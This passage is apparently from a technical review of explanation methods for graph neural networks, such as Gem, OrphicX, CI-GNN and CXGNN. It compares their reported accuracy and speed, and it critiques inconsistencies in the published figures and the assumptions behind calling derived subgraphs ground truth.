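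An encoder with three graph-convolutional layers turns this information into 16 numbers for each node. The decoder then calculates a value for the edge between nodes i and j:

value = σ(zᵢ · zⱼ)

Here zᵢ and zⱼ are the two nodes' lists of numbers. The dot product multiplies them position by position and adds up the results, and σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. For example, with two numbers per node instead of 16, (1, 2) and (0.5, 1) have a dot product of 2.5 and a value of 0.92, while (1, 2) and (−1, 0) have a dot product of −1 and a value of 0.27. Training reduces the squared difference between these values and the distilled contributions. For a new graph, the explanation is the K edges with the highest values.

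In node classification, the position labels replace the nodes' features. Two neighbours of the target with identical connections therefore get identical values, even if the GNN relies on only one of them because of its features. This does no harm in tests where position alone determines the correct class, but it could matter in a social network where people's ages or occupations affect the prediction.

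Lin and colleagues compared Gem with two other methods. GNNExplainer runs a new search for each prediction to find a small set of edges that preserves it. PGExplainer, from 2020, trains one network to explain many predictions, as Gem does, but it needs the numbers the target GNN computes internally for each node. Gem needs only the GNN's outputs and the true labels of the training examples, so it can explain a GNN whose internal workings are hidden.

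### Houses, cycles and molecules

The experiments used two synthetic datasets and two real ones. In the synthetic datasets, a planted motif determines the labels. BA-Shapes attaches 80 five-node "houses" to a random network of 300 nodes, and the GNN classifies each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house or as outside one. Tree-Cycles attaches 80 six-node rings to a binary tree, and the GNN separates ring nodes from tree nodes. Both motifs have six edges. Mutag contains 4,337 molecules, labeled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium, and NCI1 contains 4,110 compounds, labeled by their activity against cancer cells.

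To measure explanation accuracy, Lin and colleagues gave the GNN only the K edges of each explanation and calculated how often its prediction was right. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

| Dataset and number of edges kept | Gem | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes, 5 | 93.4 | 82.4 | 71.9 |
| BA-Shapes, 6 | 97.1 | 88.2 | 90.7 |
| BA-Shapes, 9 | 99.3 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
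| Tree-Cycles, 6 | 86.1 | 14.3 | 94.4 |
| Tree-Cycles, 8 | 92.5 | 74.6 | 77.0 |
| Tree-Cycles, 10 | 95.4 | 96.1 | 89.4 |
| Mutag, 15 | 66.3 | 67.1 | |
| Mutag, 20 | 78.0 | 74.9 | |
| Mutag, 30 | 83.4 | 80.9 | |
| NCI1, 15 | 56.9 | 59.3 | |
| NCI1, 20 | 65.3 | 61.8 | |
| NCI1, 30 | 72.8 | 72.0 | |

Gem did best in most of these tests. The paper reports a gain of up to 30%, which comes from BA-Shapes with five edges, and describes it as a gain over GNNExplainer. However, Gem's 93.4 is only 13% higher than GNNExplainer's 82.4, but 30% higher than PGExplainer's 71.9.

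Larger explanations can be less accurate. On Tree-Cycles, PGExplainer clearly outperformed the other methods when explanations had six edges, exactly enough for the ring. With eight edges, its accuracy was 17 points lower, perhaps because the extra edges came from the tree and changed the GNN's prediction.

The results on molecules give Gem only limited support. The average molecule has 30 bonds in Mutag and 32 in NCI1, so an explanation with 15 edges contains about half the molecule and one with 30 contains nearly all of it. With 15 edges, GNNExplainer narrowly beat Gem on both datasets, and on NCI1 neither method was far above the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. Gem was about three points ahead with 20 edges, but those explanations contained about two-thirds of an average molecule.

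PGExplainer does not appear in these rows because it needs a specified motif. On Mutag it assumes that the chemical groups NO₂ and NH₂ make molecules mutagenic, and it explains only mutagenic molecules that contain at least one of them. With 15-edge explanations of these molecules, Gem scored 64.0%, GNNExplainer 60.0% and PGExplainer 22.5%.

The assumption about motifs is doubtful, since NH₂ occurs in 251 harmless molecules as well as 501 mutagenic ones. Lin and colleagues show two mutagenic molecules in which PGExplainer found the NO₂ group, but the GNN gave the resulting subgraphs a low probability of being mutagenic. Gem's subgraphs also included a carbon ring, and the GNN classified them as mutagenic. A group that chemists recognize as important may therefore not be enough for the GNN to classify a subgraph as mutagenic.

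### How good the training targets were

Lin and colleagues also measured the accuracy of the distilled subgraphs. With 15 edges, it was 90.7% on Mutag and 82.0% on NCI1, both about 25 points higher than the trained explainer's. The deletion algorithm found small subgraphs that the GNN classified well, but the explainer learned to reproduce them only in part. Some of this gap is unavoidable because the distillation uses the true label and the explainer does not.

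With 30 edges, the distilled subgraphs from NCI1 reached 97.1% explanation accuracy, although the GNN was only 78.6% accurate on the dataset. Lin and colleagues justify this metric by arguing that an explanation should lead to the same prediction as the whole graph. But a score this far above the GNN's own accuracy would make more sense if the metric counted correct labels, because the algorithm deletes the edges that mislead the GNN. A subgraph that corrects one of the GNN's errors would then count as a success.

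The trained explainer's main advantage is speed. Lin and colleagues report these times per explanation, in milliseconds.

| Method | BA-Shapes | Tree-Cycles | Mutag | NCI1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 265.2 | 204.5 | 257.6 | 259.8 |
| PGExplainer | 6.7 | 6.5 | 5.5 | |
| Gem | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The paper's claimed speed-up of up to 110 times matches the comparison with PGExplainer on Mutag. On BA-Shapes, Gem was about 13 times as fast as PGExplainer.

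These times exclude preparation. Distilling 1,000 molecules from Mutag took 90 seconds, and training the explainer on about as many took roughly 6 seconds more. GNNExplainer could produce about 370 explanations in that time, so Gem saves time only for someone who needs more than that. Distillation took 90 milliseconds per molecule, about a third of GNNExplainer's time, so running it directly is faster for a molecule with a known label. Its explanations were also much more accurate than GNNExplainer's.

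### Checking generated explanations with a second network

Gem's distillation selects each edge independently of the others, apart from the recalculated losses and the connection rule. *OrphicX* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2022) drops the deletion step and trains a network to separate causal from non-causal factors in a compressed description of the graph.

*ACGAN-GNNExplainer* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) simplifies the deletion step. It hides each edge in turn, measures how much the GNN's predicted probability changes, and takes the edges with the largest changes as the "real" explanation. This scores the GNN's output instead of its error, so in principle it needs no true labels. Gem partly solved the problem of substitutes by recalculating after each deletion, but *ACGAN-GNNExplainer* leaves this recalculation out.

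The explainer consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator receives a graph and the GNN's prediction and outputs a weight for every edge. The discriminator learns to distinguish derived explanations from generated ones and also predicts the class of each. The generator learns to produce explanations that the discriminator classifies as derived and assigns to the correct class.

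Li and colleagues found that this training alone gave unsatisfactory fidelity, so they added a penalty for any difference between the GNN's outputs on the explanation and on the whole graph. The penalty had a weight of 2 for the synthetic datasets, 4 for Mutag and 4.5 for NCI1. Because the method's results partly reflect this penalty, they are weak evidence that the derived explanations were correct.

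On BA-Shapes, Gem still did better with five edges (94% against 79%) and six edges (97% against 85%). The two methods tied with seven edges, and with nine the new method reached 100% while Gem stayed at 97%. These scores are all multiples of 1/34, which suggests that the test used 34 nodes and that the difference between 97% and 100% is a single node. With half of the edges, the new method scored 66% on NCI1, against 60% for GNNExplainer and 56% for Gem, but on Mutag it only equalled GNNExplainer.

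These results also indicate that explanation accuracy counts correct labels, although Li and colleagues define it as the share of cases in which the GNN makes the same prediction from the explanation as from the whole graph. They report that, with nine edges on BA-Shapes, the GNN was 5.9 points more accurate when given only the new method's explanations than when given the whole graphs. Some predictions must therefore have changed from wrong to right, so agreement must have been below 100%. The published explanation accuracy, however, is exactly 100%. An explainer can raise a score based on correct labels by leaving out whatever misled the GNN, which hides the errors a developer would most want to understand.

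### Building the criterion into the classifier

Gem and ACGAN-GNNExplainer explain a GNN after training. *CI-GNN* (Zheng, Yu and Chen, 2023) builds Granger's comparison into the classifier itself, to diagnose psychiatric disorders from brain scans. It represents each scan as a graph of 116 brain regions, with edges based on correlations between the regions' activity.

An encoder compresses the graph into two sets of numbers, α and β. Zheng and colleagues assume that α causes the label Y, and that β is only correlated with it. Training creates this division by maximizing

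I(α; Y | β) − I(α; β)

The first term has the same form as transfer entropy, with α in place of X's past and β in place of Y's past. The second term is the information that α and β share, which training is meant to keep low so that the two do not encode the same information. A decoder like Gem's then turns α into a subgraph, which is the classifier's only input.

Zheng and colleagues tested the method on scans of people with autism, depression or schizophrenia and of people without these disorders. The table gives the accuracy of CI-GNN and the best other method on each dataset.

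| Disorder | People | CI-GNN | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autism | 1,099 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Depression | 1,604 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Schizophrenia | 184 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The figures are averages over three runs, each tested on a tenth of the data. For schizophrenia, that is about 18 people, so the four-point advantage amounts to less than one person per run. For autism, the best of the other methods was a support vector machine, a standard classifier that is not a graph neural network.

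On BA-2Motif, a synthetic dataset in which each graph contains either a house or a ring, CI-GNN reached an accuracy of 0.99. This result depended heavily on the type of GNN used as the classifier. With a GCN and the same causal term, accuracy was only 0.62.

Removing the causal terms lowered accuracy on every dataset, so they helped with classification. However, α and β were only partly separated. On BA-2Motif, a measure of the dependence between them fell from 0.044 to 0.032 over 100 rounds of training, compared with 0.043 without the second term.

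The classifier receives only the subgraph, so there is no separate explainer that could misrepresent the classifier's input. But the encoder calculates α from the whole brain graph, so the weight of an edge inside the subgraph can carry information about edges outside it. A psychiatrist who sees a strong connection between two regions can't be sure that the diagnosis depended on those regions alone.

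Zheng and colleagues prove that their first term measures the effect of α on Y in Granger's sense. They add that it equals an interventional measure, but this relies on their assumption about which factors cause the label. Suppose many patients with depression take a drug that strengthens the connection between two brain regions. The stronger connection helps to predict the diagnosis, so training may put it into α, even though the treatment caused it.

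### Explaining suspected fraud

*Detecting Fraud in Financial Networks* (Nguyen, Boersma and Acar, 2025) applies Gem's deletion step to Bitcoin payments without training an explainer. The graph has 203,769 transactions and 822,942 wallets, with edges between wallets and the transactions they take part in. About 2% of each are labelled fraudulent, and most are unlabelled. A GNN learns from the labelled nodes and also learns to reconstruct the graph, so it can use the unlabelled ones.

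To explain a prediction, the algorithm deletes the edges within four steps of the wallet or transaction one at a time and records how much the loss rises each time. It keeps the ten edges with the largest rises that form a connected subgraph. For an unlabelled wallet, an investigator would have to measure the loss against the GNN's own prediction.

Nguyen and colleagues show two examples. The table gives the probability that the GNN assigned to its original verdict.

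| | All edges | Best 10 edges | Best 6 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallet flagged as fraudulent | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Transaction cleared as legitimate | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

They take the ten-edge results as proof that these edges were the main reason for the verdicts. The edges were clearly enough to reproduce the verdicts, but there are only two examples, and a fair test would also try ten randomly chosen edges.

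The rise from 0.84 to 0.96 also means that some of the deleted edges must, at least in combination, have counted against the fraud verdict. An investigator who sees only the edges that support the verdict may miss evidence that the wallet's owner is innocent. Listing the edges with the most negative contributions separately would solve this problem without extra computation, because the algorithm has already tested them.

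A bank would also have to accept less accurate detection in return for these explanations. The published precision and recall imply F1 scores of 0.79 for wallets and 0.77 for transactions, while XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.89 and 0.92 on the same data. The published F1 scores of 0.806 and 0.807 can't be right, because an F1 score always lies between precision and recall, and each of these is higher than both.

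The data cover 49 two-week periods, but the model ignores their order. A payment made months after a suspicious transaction could therefore appear among its "causes", even though Granger's first principle is that a cause must precede its effect. Nguyen and colleagues recommend adding the time dimension and warn that hidden confounders can also make a Granger-based explanation misleading.

### Graphs that change over time

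Some GNNs work on graphs that change over time. *GRExplainer* (2025) distinguishes two ways to record such a graph: as a series of snapshots, or as a stream of timestamped events such as messages or purchases. The GNN predicts future interactions, and an explanation is a small set of past ones. Granger's requirement that a cause come before its effect therefore again refers to actual time, which it did not when Gem applied the criterion to graphs with no time information.

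*GRExplainer* looks for the set of interactions, within a size limit, that has the highest mutual information with the GNN's prediction, meaning the set that on its own leaves the least uncertainty about that prediction. It does not score interactions by leaving them out one at a time. Its approach therefore resembles Gem's requirement for a subgraph more than Gem's score for a single edge.

Applying Gem's deletion step to a stream of events would be harder than applying it to a fixed graph, because many GNNs that process such streams keep a memory for each node and update it after every event. For example, a customer might buy a tent in May, and a shop's model might recommend a camping stove in July. If an analyst deletes the tent only from the list of purchases that the model reads in July, the tent still affects the memory. To remove its effect completely, the analyst has to replay every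 event since May without the purchase, and scoring more events this way would require a separate replay for each one.

*Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow* (2026) finds a similar gap in two explainers, TGNNExplainer and TempME. Both mainly explain the last stages of the computation and overlook how earlier events shaped the memory, so they can miss the influence of events from long ago, such as the tent.

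## Whether the derived subgraphs deserve to be called ground truth

Lin and colleagues call Gem's distilled subgraphs ground truth, although they calculated them from the target GNN's errors. Researchers also use the term for a motif planted in a synthetic graph and for the part of a real graph that an expert considers responsible for its label. Motifs and expert annotations mark the part of the graph that determines the correct answer, but an explanation of a GNN has to identify the part that determines the GNN's answer, which may be different.

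### A house recognized by its roof

Suppose that every graph contains either a house or a ring, as in BA-2Motif, and that a GNN has learned to classify a graph as "house" if it contains a triangle and "ring" otherwise. The house is a square with a triangular roof, so three of its six edges form the triangle. If the rest of the graph never contains a triangle, the GNN is always right.

A correct explanation of the answer "house" consists of the three edges of the triangle, which are only half of the planted motif. A correct explanation of the answer "ring" contains none of the ring's edges, because the GNN would give the same answer if the ring were broken, so it scores zero against the planted ring. An explainer that outlined the whole motif would get full marks in both cases, even though its explanations of the GNN would be wrong.

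*DT+GNN* (2022), which builds GNNs out of decision trees so that people can read their rules, reports something similar. One such network, trained to tell houses from rings, learned to recognise only houses and treated rings as "not houses". On Tree-Cycles, one of the datasets used to test Gem, the network identified ring nodes by checking whether their neighbours had exactly two neighbours each. Most nodes inside a binary tree have three neighbours and the outermost have one, so this rule works without tracing the ring. The data allowed the GNNs in Gem's experiments to take these shortcuts, though they may not have done so.

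*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Himmelhuber, 2021) found that a square or a triangle predicted the labels of house nodes nearly as well as the whole house. It proposes using the smallest pattern that predicts well as the ground truth. This removes surplus edges, but if a square and a triangle predict equally well, the data can't show which one a particular GNN uses.

A mismatch with the planted motif can mean that the explainer failed or that the GNN relies on something else. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) generates a typical graph for each class. These graphs matched the motif for two classes and differed from it for two others. The paper interprets the differences as a sign that the GNN was using features that were only partly correct.

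Even a high score against the motif may mean little. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes pitfalls that Faber and colleagues identified in 2021, including benchmarks on which an explainer can do well by listing a node's nearest neighbours. According to *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022), even randomly chosen edges can recover the ground truth in some benchmarks. That paper introduces a graph generator designed to avoid this.

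### What chemists know about Mutag

Expert labels have the same limitation as motifs, and the expert's rule may also have exceptions. Lin and colleagues report that 32% of the harmless molecules in Mutag contain NO₂ or NH₂, the groups that PGExplainer treats as the reason for mutagenicity, but the counts they give don't support that percentage.

| Group | Mutagenic molecules | Harmless molecules |
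|---|---|---|
| NO₂ | 596 | 97 |
| NH₂ | 501 | 251 |
| Total | 1,097 | 348 |

The 348 harmless cases equal 32% of the 1,097 mutagenic ones, so the published figure is probably the ratio of harmless to mutagenic cases. It could be a share of all harmless molecules only if at most about 1,090 of Mutag's 4,337 molecules were harmless. The counts still support the main point, since 348 molecules with NH₂ are harmless. A GNN that classifies most of these correctly must be using something besides NH₂.

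For *OrphicX*, Lin and colleagues asked a biochemical engineer to mark more specific patterns: carbon rings with an attached group such as NO₂, NH₂ or N=N. Of the 933 molecules with such a pattern, 739 are mutagenic. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that the patterns are sufficient for mutagenicity, but 21% of the molecules with one are not mutagenic. The patterns also occur in fewer than a quarter of all the molecules, so they cannot explain the rest.

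Gem's distilled subgraphs come closer to showing what the GNN's predictions depend on, because every contribution is a measured change in that GNN's loss. But the loss is computed against the true label, so when the GNN is wrong, distillation keeps the edges that support the correct label. For one misclassified molecule in *GANExplainer* (2023), the 15-edge explanations from GNNExplainer and GANExplainer led the GNN to repeat its wrong prediction, but the one from Gem's trained explainer did not. This is a single molecule in a paper about a competing method, but it is the kind of failure one would expect from Gem's training targets.

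### Bonds that act together

*OrphicX* also criticizes Gem for treating edges as if they were independent. The criticism is fair, and Lin and colleagues had already listed conditional independence among Gem's assumptions.

*Reinforced Causal Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which how much a bond adds to a prediction depends on the bonds already present. A GNN predicted a 0.72 probability that a molecule was mutagenic when given only one nitrogen–oxygen bond, and 0.95 when given both bonds of an NO₂ group. A nitrogen–carbon bond alone gave 0.31, and adding a carbon–carbon bond raised this only to 0.35.

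Gem's distillation recalculates the loss after every deletion, which stops it from deleting both of two interchangeable bonds. But the original single-bond scores still determine the order, and the algorithm never reverses a deletion. Suppose a GNN classifies a molecule as toxic if it has bond A, or both B and C, and a particular molecule has all three. Deleting any one of them changes nothing, so all three contributions are zero and their order is arbitrary.

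If B comes first, the algorithm deletes B and C and keeps A, which is the smallest correct explanation. If A comes first, the algorithm deletes A and must keep both B and C. If k is 1, the last step then deletes B or C, and the remaining bond isn't enough for the prediction. This step ranks bonds by weights recorded one at a time, so it brings back the independence assumption that the recalculation had partly removed.

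RC-Explainer, the method of Wang and colleagues, starts with an empty graph and adds one edge at a time. It scores each edge by how much it improves the prediction given the edges already chosen, so the second nitrogen–oxygen bond gets credit for the rise from 0.72 to 0.95. In the toxic molecule, it would choose A first. If the molecule had only B and C, neither would help by itself, and a purely step-by-step method would have no basis for starting with either. But RC-Explainer is trained on the rewards from whole sequences, so it could learn to pick an edge that becomes useful only later.

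This approach also has a drawback. The 0.72 is the GNN's output for an out-of-distribution input, because a single nitrogen–oxygen bond is not a molecule.

### How OrphicX intervenes

The encoder in *OrphicX* describes each node with 16 numbers, of which three are meant to be causal factors and 13 spurious ones. A decoder reconstructs the graph from all 16. The explanation consists of edge weights that the decoder produces from the three causal factors alone, rather than by scoring each edge separately.

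To measure the influence of the causal factors, *OrphicX* sets them to chosen values and generates graphs in which everything else varies. It then averages the GNN's predictions:

P(y | do(Z)) = Σ P(y | Z, X) P(X)

Z stands for the causal factors and y for the prediction. The sum runs over X, the node attributes, such as the types of atoms. *OrphicX* treats these attributes as a confounder because they are related to the graph's structure and affect the GNN's prediction directly. The formula weights each attribute by how common it is in the whole dataset. In the job-training example, the same weighting by motivation would correctly show that the programme has no effect.

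One estimate uses 25,000 graphs, two for each combination of 25 settings of the causal factors, five sets of attributes and 100 draws of the spurious factors. Training rewards causal factors that strongly affect the prediction. It also penalizes poor reconstructions, large explanations and any difference between the GNN's outputs on the explanation and on the whole graph. Unlike Gem, *OrphicX* needs the GNN's gradients for this, but it doesn't need true labels and so avoids Gem's problem with wrong predictions.

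The adjustment is valid only if the assumed causal graph is right. The calculation also combines the atoms of one molecule with the bonds of another, which can produce chemically impossible molecules. It intervenes on the 16 numbers rather than on the edges a user sees. Only the penalty for different outputs ties those edges directly to the prediction, so good fidelity is weak evidence that the causal part works.

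Lin and colleagues tested the division into causal and spurious factors by adding noise to each group. Strong noise in the three causal factors lowered the GNN's accuracy on Mutag from 93.5% to 82.6%, while the same noise in the spurious factors lowered it only to 92.6%, so the causal factors do matter more.

Lin and colleagues also trained *OrphicX* on molecules with one kind of node attributes and evaluated it on molecules with another. With 70% of the edges kept, explanation accuracy on Mutag fell from 77.2% to 67.1%. They call the method robust to this change, which is a generous description of a ten-point loss. Accuracy fell less when more edges were kept, and on NCI1 it rose slightly with 90% kept.

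### Gem's scores in the OrphicX paper

Lin and colleagues also retested Gem. The table gives explanation accuracy in percent, first from the Gem paper and then from the *OrphicX* paper.

| Dataset and number of edges kept | Gem | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes, 5 | 93.4 → 64.7 | 82.4 → 67.6 | 71.9 → 59.5 |
| BA-Shapes, 6 | 97.1 → 94.1 | 88.2 → 67.6 | 90.7 → 59.5 |
| Tree-Cycles, 6 | 86.1 → 74.3 | 14.3 → 20.0 | 94.4 → 76.2 |
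| Tree-Cycles, 8 | 92.5 → 100 | 74.6 → 74.3 | 77.0 → 91.3 |

With five edges on BA-Shapes, Gem's score fell by 29 points, and it lost its lead over GNNExplainer. The other two methods also fell sharply, so the drop shouldn't be blamed on Gem alone. The *OrphicX* paper checks whether the GNN makes the same prediction from the explanation as from the whole graph, whereas the original figures appear to count correct labels. But the GNN was 94.1% accurate on BA-Shapes in both papers, so this difference in measurement could account for only about six of the 29 points. The rest may come from differences in the trained GNN, the explainer or the test nodes.

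The experiments with ACGAN-GNNExplainer, by a different team, gave Gem 94% with five edges, close to the original figure. Gem's result at this size is therefore unstable. With six edges, the size of the whole house, all three papers report between 94% and 97% for Gem. A comparison at one size can mislead. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) averages its scores over several sizes and reports how far each departs from the average.

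*OrphicX* did better than Gem in most of these tests. With five edges on BA-Shapes it reached 82.4%, and with 70% of the edges on Mutag it scored 77.2% against Gem's 71.4%. *OrphicX* was likely to have some advantage on this measure because it trains directly on the similarity between the two outputs.

Gem also did poorly on edge AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen edge of the motif gets a higher weight than a randomly chosen edge outside it. Lin and colleagues suspect that distillation breaks up the patterns people would recognize. That is plausible, but a low edge AUC needn't be a fault. If the GNN used only the triangular roof of the house, and Gem gave weight only to the roof, three of the six house edges would rank above everything outside the house and the other three would tie with the outside edges. The edge AUC would be 0.75 instead of 1, even though Gem had named exactly the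 edges the GNN used.

### CXGNN and the cause of the label

In *Graph Neural Network Causal Explanation via Neural Causal Models*, Behnam and Wang (2024) reject the Granger approach altogether. They argue that Granger causality can show that one variable helps predict another, but not which one causes the other.

Granger causality can get the direction of causation wrong in recorded data. Two series linked within a single time step improve each other's predictions equally, and measurement noise can reverse an apparent link. This is not a good objection to Gem, because a GNN computes its output from the edges, which fixes the direction.

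Their own method, CXGNN, builds a structural causal model around each node. The variables are the labels of that node and its neighbours, along with unobserved influences from nodes and edges. A small neural network learns the model's equations. CXGNN then sets a neighbour's label to a given value and calculates how likely the central node's label becomes. After doing this for every node, it returns the neighbourhood of the node with the highest expected label as the explanation.

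Calling the derived subgraphs ground truth requires strong assumptions. The labels must influence one another along the graph's edges, and the cause must lie within the neighbourhood of one node. Behnam and Wang acknowledge that the causal structure can't be determined from observed graphs and labels alone, so the analyst has to supply it.

Their worked example also contains an error. In a graph of four nodes, they calculate a probability of 0.5 that A is 1 when C is observed to be 1, and 0.58 when someone sets C to 1. To get 0.58, they add the probability of one event among the cases where C is 1 to the probability of another among the cases where C is 0. But the do-operator sets C to 1 in every case. With their table, this gives 0.5, so the example shows no difference between observing C to be 1 and setting it to 1.

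The larger problem is that CXGNN looks for the cause of the label, which is a reasonable aim but doesn't explain the model. The published algorithm takes a graph and its labels and never runs the target GNN. If one GNN recognized houses by the roof and another by the square, and both were always right, CXGNN would give them the same explanation.

In the synthetic experiments, Behnam and Wang set a node's label to 1 if it belongs to the planted motif and to 0 otherwise. CXGNN therefore learns from the same information that later serves as the ground truth. The table shows the results, in percent, for graphs that contain a house.

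| Method | House nodes included | Explanation nodes that belong to the house | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gem | 98.2 | 39.2 | 0.8 |
| GNNExplainer | 75.6 | 37.6 | 0.2 |
| OrphicX | 88.0 | 98.1 | 39.0 |
| RC-Explainer | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| CXGNN | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Behnam and Wang call the first measure accuracy and the second recall, though most researchers call the second precision. Gem's explanations must have contained nearly the whole graph, because its scores are close to those of an explanation that included every node. The graphs have 12 nodes on average and the house has five, so such an explanation would cover 100% of the house, and about 42% of its nodes would belong to the house.

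At that size, Gem could hardly ever match a five-node house exactly, however well it ranked the edges. The 0.8% is therefore a poor measure of its ranking, and the 98.2% is no achievement either. A fair retest would have limited Gem to the six edges of the house.

When the rest of the graph was a tree, CXGNN reportedly matched the house exactly in 99.4% of cases, while no other method did so in more than 3.8%. Yet only 61.67% of the nodes in CXGNN's explanations belonged to the house. CXGNN's two figures can't both be right, because an exact match contains only house nodes, so the second figure would have to be at least 99.4%.

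The task on real molecules was to recognize a benzene ring in one dataset and a combination of fluoride and carbonyl groups in the other. CXGNN's published match rates were 66.67% and 75.00%, while Gem scored zero on both. But an explanation counted as a match for CXGNN if it lay entirely within the correct pattern and covered at least 60% of it. Behnam and Wang put CXGNN's rate at about 30% under the exact criterion used for the synthetic graphs.

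These results also conflict with each other. An explanation that lies within the correct pattern contains no wrong nodes, so if two-thirds of the benzene explanations did this, the average share of correct nodes per explanation would be at least two-thirds. The published figure is 21.35%. Until someone resolves these conflicts, the comparison is weak evidence against Gem or for CXGNN.

### Tests that resemble the method

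Gem's original evaluation is partly circular. Distillation keeps edges that the GNN needs for a good prediction, and the evaluation then tests whether the GNN predicts well from the edges that Gem keeps. A high score shows that the explainer has learned to find such subgraphs in new graphs, but not that they were the right training targets.

In Gem's defence, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer also look for subgraphs that preserve the prediction, and Lin and colleagues argue that all three methods approximate solutions to the same problem. This makes the test a reasonable way to rank them, but if all three rest on the same mistaken definition of an explanation, the test won't reveal the mistake.

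Di Mauro and colleagues measured how much a test can favour methods that resemble it. They ranked edges once by taking them out of the graph and once by silencing their messages while leaving the scaling unchanged. They then tested each ranking with both kinds of removal, removing up to half of the edges, starting with the highest-ranked, and recording how much the GNN's output changed.

In nine of 11 combinations of dataset and GNN, each ranking caused the larger change under the kind of removal used to build it. The pattern appeared in all 11 when the two directions of an edge were treated as one unit. In control GNNs that add up messages without scaling them, both kinds of removal are equivalent, and the results agreed almost exactly. For GNNExplainer, the pattern appeared in only four of 11 combinations. The experiments did not include Gem, but Gem removes edges from the graph both to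 build its subgraphs and to test them, so it may benefit from the same match.

Keeping only the explanation also gives the GNN an unusual input. *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection* (2025) notes that explainers often return several disconnected pieces of a graph that was originally connected. A GNN trained on connected graphs may do badly on these pieces even if it relied on those edges for its original prediction. Gem's connection rule prevents disconnected pieces for molecules, but a ring without the rest of its molecule is still unlike most training examples.

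One remedy is to retrain the GNN on graphs with edges removed, so that its training data includes incomplete graphs. But the retrained GNN may use different information from the one that needed explaining, just as a new ice-cream model trained without the noon temperature may differ from the original.

*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses explanations to guide the training of a GNN, then tests that GNN on graphs unlike the training data. Explanations score well if they identify a lasting cause of the label. A correct explanation of a GNN that relied on a shortcut would probably score badly, as the triangle did against the house.

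The existing measures also disagree with one another. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) showed in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* that an explanation can be highly faithful by one measure and unfaithful by another. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) adds that scores based on a model's raw outputs are meaningful for a single trained GNN but unreliable across different GNNs.

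A more serious failure affects GNNs that select a subgraph and classify the graph from it, as CI-GNN does. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) proves that many such networks can be as accurate as possible while their explanations have nothing to do with how they infer the label. For example, the part that selects the subgraph could determine the class from the whole graph, then pass on one meaningless node for "toxic" and another for "harmless". The classifier would need only that node, so keeping just the explanation would preserve the prediction.

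Azzolin and colleagues found that most measures of faithfulness can miss such explanations, which may arise by accident or because someone wants to hide the use of sensitive attributes. They propose a measure that detects these explanations. Gem is less exposed to this problem because its target GNN is already trained and can't learn a code shared with the explainer. But the result confirms that an explanation can preserve a prediction and still be incorrect.

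*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) warns that fidelity can also favour explanations with redundant edges. It prefers to compare explanations with annotated patterns, but only on datasets where researchers have checked that the models use those patterns. The same standard would suit Gem. Researchers could run its distillation on a GNN with a known rule, such as the decision-tree network that recognizes houses but not rings, and check whether the distilled subgraphs contain the edges the rule uses.
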